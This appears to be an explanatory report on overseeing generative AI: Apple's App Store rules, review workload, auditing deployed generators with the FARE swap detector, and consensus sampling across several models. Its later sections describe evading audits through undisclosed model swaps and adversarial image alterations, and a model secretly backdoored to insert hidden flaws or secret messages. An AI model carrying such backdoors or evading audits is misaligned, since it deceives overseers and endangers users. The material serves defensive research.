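Apple faced much the same problem with user posts before generative AI. An app reviewer can't read posts that users haven't written yet, so guideline 1.2 requires the app to have a filter for objectionable material, a way to report it, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details, all of which the reviewer can check for.

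In October 2026, Apple extended this approach to AI-made intimate images. Mendes (2026) reports in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified dozens of "nudify" apps in the store in January and found in April that the store's search suggestions and advertisements were steering users to them. The new rules appear in Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of notices to developers. Guideline 1.2 now explicitly requires apps to block intimate images of people who have not consented, including AI-made ones, and to take down any that get through. Developers who lack adequate safeguards, or who don't fix violations after a warning, risk removal. The notice doesn't define "adequate" with a miss rate or any other figure.

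A new guideline, 2.5.19, covers apps that developers misrepresent during review and change after approval, for example by adding features that were not in the submitted version. An app that hides an "undress" button until it is in the store clearly breaks this rule. A photo editor whose supplier installs a newer model is a harder case. The buttons stay the same, but the new model may be easier to trick into undressing people, and it is unclear from Apple's notice whether such an update counts as a new feature.

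Apple also asks developers to declare what their generators may do. Since November 16, it has asked in its age-rating questionnaire whether an app includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Apps with such a companion are rated at least 18+. As with Steam's survey, Apple depends on honest answers, since a reviewer may not learn from a short chat how the companion behaves after weeks of use.

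### More apps to review one by one

Apple still reviews every app and update individually, though generative tools have made apps much easier to produce. *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) cites a statement at Apple's June developer conference that developers submit over 1,000 apps an hour. The 2025 total already works out to about 1,040 submissions an hour, so the June figure doesn't show a large increase.

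The growth is clearer among new apps. Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that new releases doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads rose by only 2%. If downloads of new apps also rose by 2%, each new app got about half as many as before. At a constant cost per review, the cost of reviewing a new app would about double per download. The effect on the whole store is smaller because many submissions are updates to older apps.

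The OECD's AI-generated summary *AI-Powered Vibe Coding Overwhelms Apple's App Store Review Process* (2026) mentions an 84% surge in submissions and approval delays of up to 30 days. The 84% can hardly refer to all submissions, because the early 2026 figure of 200,000 a week is only about 14% above the 2025 average. It may refer to new apps alone. Individual developers do report long waits, as in *Waited Almost a Month, Only to Get Rejected for “Hidden Features”*, a post on Apple's developer forum that also disputes the reasons for the rejection. Such complaints are compatible with Apple's claim that it completes 90% of reviews within 48 hours, because at 200,000 submissions a week, 20,000 would still take longer.

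In June, Apple tightened its rules against low-quality apps. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that Apple may also remove an app whose developer has no plan for handling content violations. This again moves some of the work from Apple's reviewers to developers.

### What approving a generator requires

A store or regulator that wants to approve a generator first has to define exactly what it is approving. The model's weights (its learned numbers) are only part of the system. The instructions it receives, the filters and their thresholds, and any connection to web search can also change what users get.

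The second requirement is a test set with a pass mark, as in China's standard for generative AI services. The test requests should be new to the provider, since a model trained on them may pass without being any safer. The third is a policy on which changes need a new test. If every small repair needs one, the provider will put off repairs, including safety repairs, but if no change needs one, the approval will soon describe a system that is no longer in use.

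Approving a generator also spreads the cost of review, as approving a catalog does, although nobody has reviewed the particular output that a user will get. In *c* / *N*, *N* becomes the number of outputs that a version produces before the next test. Suppose each version requires 30,000 human judgments, at a cost of $9,600, and the provider releases a new version every week. For a service with 2.5 billion outputs a day, the test costs far less than a thousandth of a cent per output. For one with 1,000 outputs a day, it costs $1.37 per output.

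Finally, someone has to check that the approved system is the one in use. A provider could pass review with an expensive model and then switch to a cheaper one without disclosing it. A watermark wouldn't reveal the switch, because a provider that controls the watermark can add it to any model's images.

### Detecting a swapped image generator

In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) try to detect such a swap from the images alone. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, but customers and auditors usually see only a remote service. In their scheme, the provider and the auditor sign a contract that names the model and its settings, such as the number of steps used to make each picture. The auditor collects images from the certified generator and trains a detector on them. After launch, the detector tests whether a new image fits the certified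 generator.

Image generators leave faint traces in the fine texture of their pictures. The detector cuts each picture into square patches and applies a filter that suppresses the subject and keeps the differences between neighboring pixels. It then gives each patch a suspicion score and averages the highest scores. The auditor uses another 10,000 images from the certified generator to set the threshold so that about 1% of genuine images score above it.

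The auditor has no examples from the generator that a dishonest provider might substitute, so the training procedure makes stand-ins by blurring, compressing, cropping or adding noise to certified images. It also makes tiny changes to patches that the detector still considers genuine. The detector learns to reject these altered examples, which tightens the boundary around the certified images. When trained without them, it caught, on average, at most 10% of swaps in each of the four main tests.

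With the full method and a false alarm rate of about 1%, the average detection rates from a single image were as follows:

| Undeclared change | Swapped images detected |
| --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion replaced by a different generator | 99.5% |
| StyleGAN replaced by a version trained with other settings | 96.4% |
| One version of Stable Diffusion replaced by another | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, strongly compressed weights | 98.3% |
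| Stable Diffusion 2.1, mildly compressed weights | 86.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 5 steps instead of 20 | 98.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 steps instead of 20 | 80.9% |

Yao and Juarez adapted existing methods for comparison, and none caught more than 19% of swaps in any of the main tests. The new detector has the most trouble with small cutbacks, such as halving the number of steps, because they change the pictures least. A provider might also find these cutbacks the easiest to excuse.

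A 1% false alarm rate is low enough for an audit but not for accusing a provider over one image. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 images and the provider has swapped the generator for 5% of them. At a detection rate of 92.6%, the detector flags about 46 of the 50 swapped images and about 10 of the 950 genuine ones. An honest provider would get only about 10 flags, so the total of 56 is strong evidence of a swap. But if only one of the 1,000 images came from another generator, the detector would flag about 11, and the auditor could not tell the provider from an honest one.

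At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, single-image detection of a different Stable Diffusion version fell to 62.4%. Averaging the scores of five images raised it to 98.3%. The higher figure assumes that all five images came from the substituted version, and a provider could weaken the signal by mixing in images from the genuine model. The 0.1% threshold depends on only the ten or so highest scores among the 10,000 calibration images, so the true false alarm rate could easily be 0.15%.

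Yao and Juarez also attacked their detector by altering images to make them look certified. When the alterations had to be nearly invisible, even an attacker who knew everything about the detector succeeded with less than 1% of the images it had caught. Without that limit, the success rate in one test was about 78%. A provider that cares little about picture quality might accept visible alterations.

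The method also has practical limits. It was tested on open models, not a commercial service. Under the strict contract, any undeclared change is a breach, so an auditor could not distinguish a safety improvement from a switch to a cheaper model. The detector also learns to reject compressed images unless the contract allows compression, so an auditor probably needs the original files rather than copies from a social network. A match shows only that the certified generator made the picture, which may still be a violation.

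### Releasing only what several models would say

Certifying that any one model is safe may be too difficult. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose a method that requires only some models in a group to be safe, without anyone knowing which. The method compares the probabilities that different models give to the same output. It is meant to address dangers that inspecting the output cannot reliably reveal, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or a hidden flaw in a long program.

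Suppose there are *k* models, and the provider believes that at least *s* of them are safe. The system picks a model at random, has it generate an output, and asks every model how likely it was to produce that output. It then releases the output with probability

(average of the *s* lowest probabilities) / (average of all *k* probabilities).

Otherwise it tries again, and after *R* unsuccessful rounds it abstains.

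With two models and *s* = 1, the system divides the lower probability by the average of the two. Suppose a user asks for a short password generator, and there are only three possible replies. Two are sound, and the third has a hidden weakness that somebody has trained the second model to insert:

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Released, if generated | Final result after up to three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
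| Sound program A | 60% | 50% | 91% | 78% |
| Sound program B | 39.9% | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Program with hidden weakness | 0.1% | 40% | 0.5% | 0.16% |
| No reply | | | | 6.4% |

Picking one of the two models at random and releasing its output would give the user the weak program 20% of the time. Consensus sampling reduces this to 0.16%, and no one has to recognize the weakness or know which model is corrupt.

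Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of a bad output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In the example, that limit is 3 × 0.1% = 0.3%. The proof works for any definition of a bad output, including one nobody has thought of yet. They also prove that one reply can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of a secret, which is 2 bits for three rounds.

The main difficulty is that the system will almost always abstain unless the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Such overlap is plausible for a yes or no answer or a chemical formula, but much less so for a long text. Suppose that at every token, each of two models puts 5% of its probability on words that the other would never use, and that they otherwise agree exactly. For a 100-token reply, the overlap is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Even with 100 rounds, the system would abstain about 55% of the time,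 and the limit on its risk would rise to 100 times the safer model's risk.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image requests with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. The method never released a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of requests with one round and on none with four. With so few requests, though, the true rate of bad releases could be as high as 12%. The other two sources were the same model sampled twice, so they overlapped completely, whereas two independently built image models would agree much less.

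The method does not help when the models share a fault. Somebody who secretly trains one model to misbehave on a certain phrase would have to corrupt several others as well, but some wordings that get around safeguards work on many models, and most coding models write some of the same ordinary security flaws. The method also needs exact output probabilities from every model, which a provider can calculate for its own models but often cannot get from a competitor's service.

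### Going back to a catalog

A provider can also avoid the problem by generating items in advance, having people review them, and serving only those that pass. Steam handles pre-generated content this way, with the studio using the generator and Valve reviewing the results. The innkeeper's 1,200 lines would cover 400 situations, say eight kinds of player, ten quests and five moods, with three lines for each situation. Reviewing one line a minute would take 20 hours and cost $400 at $20 an hour. If a million players each heard 100 lines, the review would cost 0.0004 cents per line heard.

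In general, let *g* be the cost of generating an item, *c* the cost of a thorough review, *u* the share of items that pass, and *d* the cost of an automatic check on a live output. Each approved item costs (*g* + *c*) / *u*, and each live output costs *g* + *d*. The catalog is therefore cheaper if people use each approved item more than

(*g* + *c*) / [*u* × (*g* + *d*)] times.

Suppose a picture costs 2 cents to generate, 5.6 cents to review and 0.1 cents to check automatically, and that 90% pass. The catalog is cheaper than generating live from the fifth use of each picture. If a text reply costs 0.1 cents to generate, 32 cents to review and 0.001 cents to check, the catalog is cheaper only after more than 350 uses. These prices are guesses, except for the reviewers' wages, but text will usually need more reuse than pictures because it is cheaper to generate. If every live output also needed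 human review, the catalog would be cheaper from the second use.

Some requests to chatbots are common enough that people could review the answers in advance. Forty questions about voting in each of 50 states would take 2,000 answers, which election officials could check and update when a deadline changes. The provider would still need a program to match each question to the right answer, and that program can make mistakes, such as giving a voter in Texas the answer for Minnesota.

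The provider gives up the ability to reply to what each user writes. The innkeeper can mention the quest the player has just finished, but cannot answer a question the studio did not foresee. Adding a blank for the player's name makes the lines feel more personal, but nobody has reviewed the finished sentences, and some players will choose a name that turns a friendly greeting into an insult.
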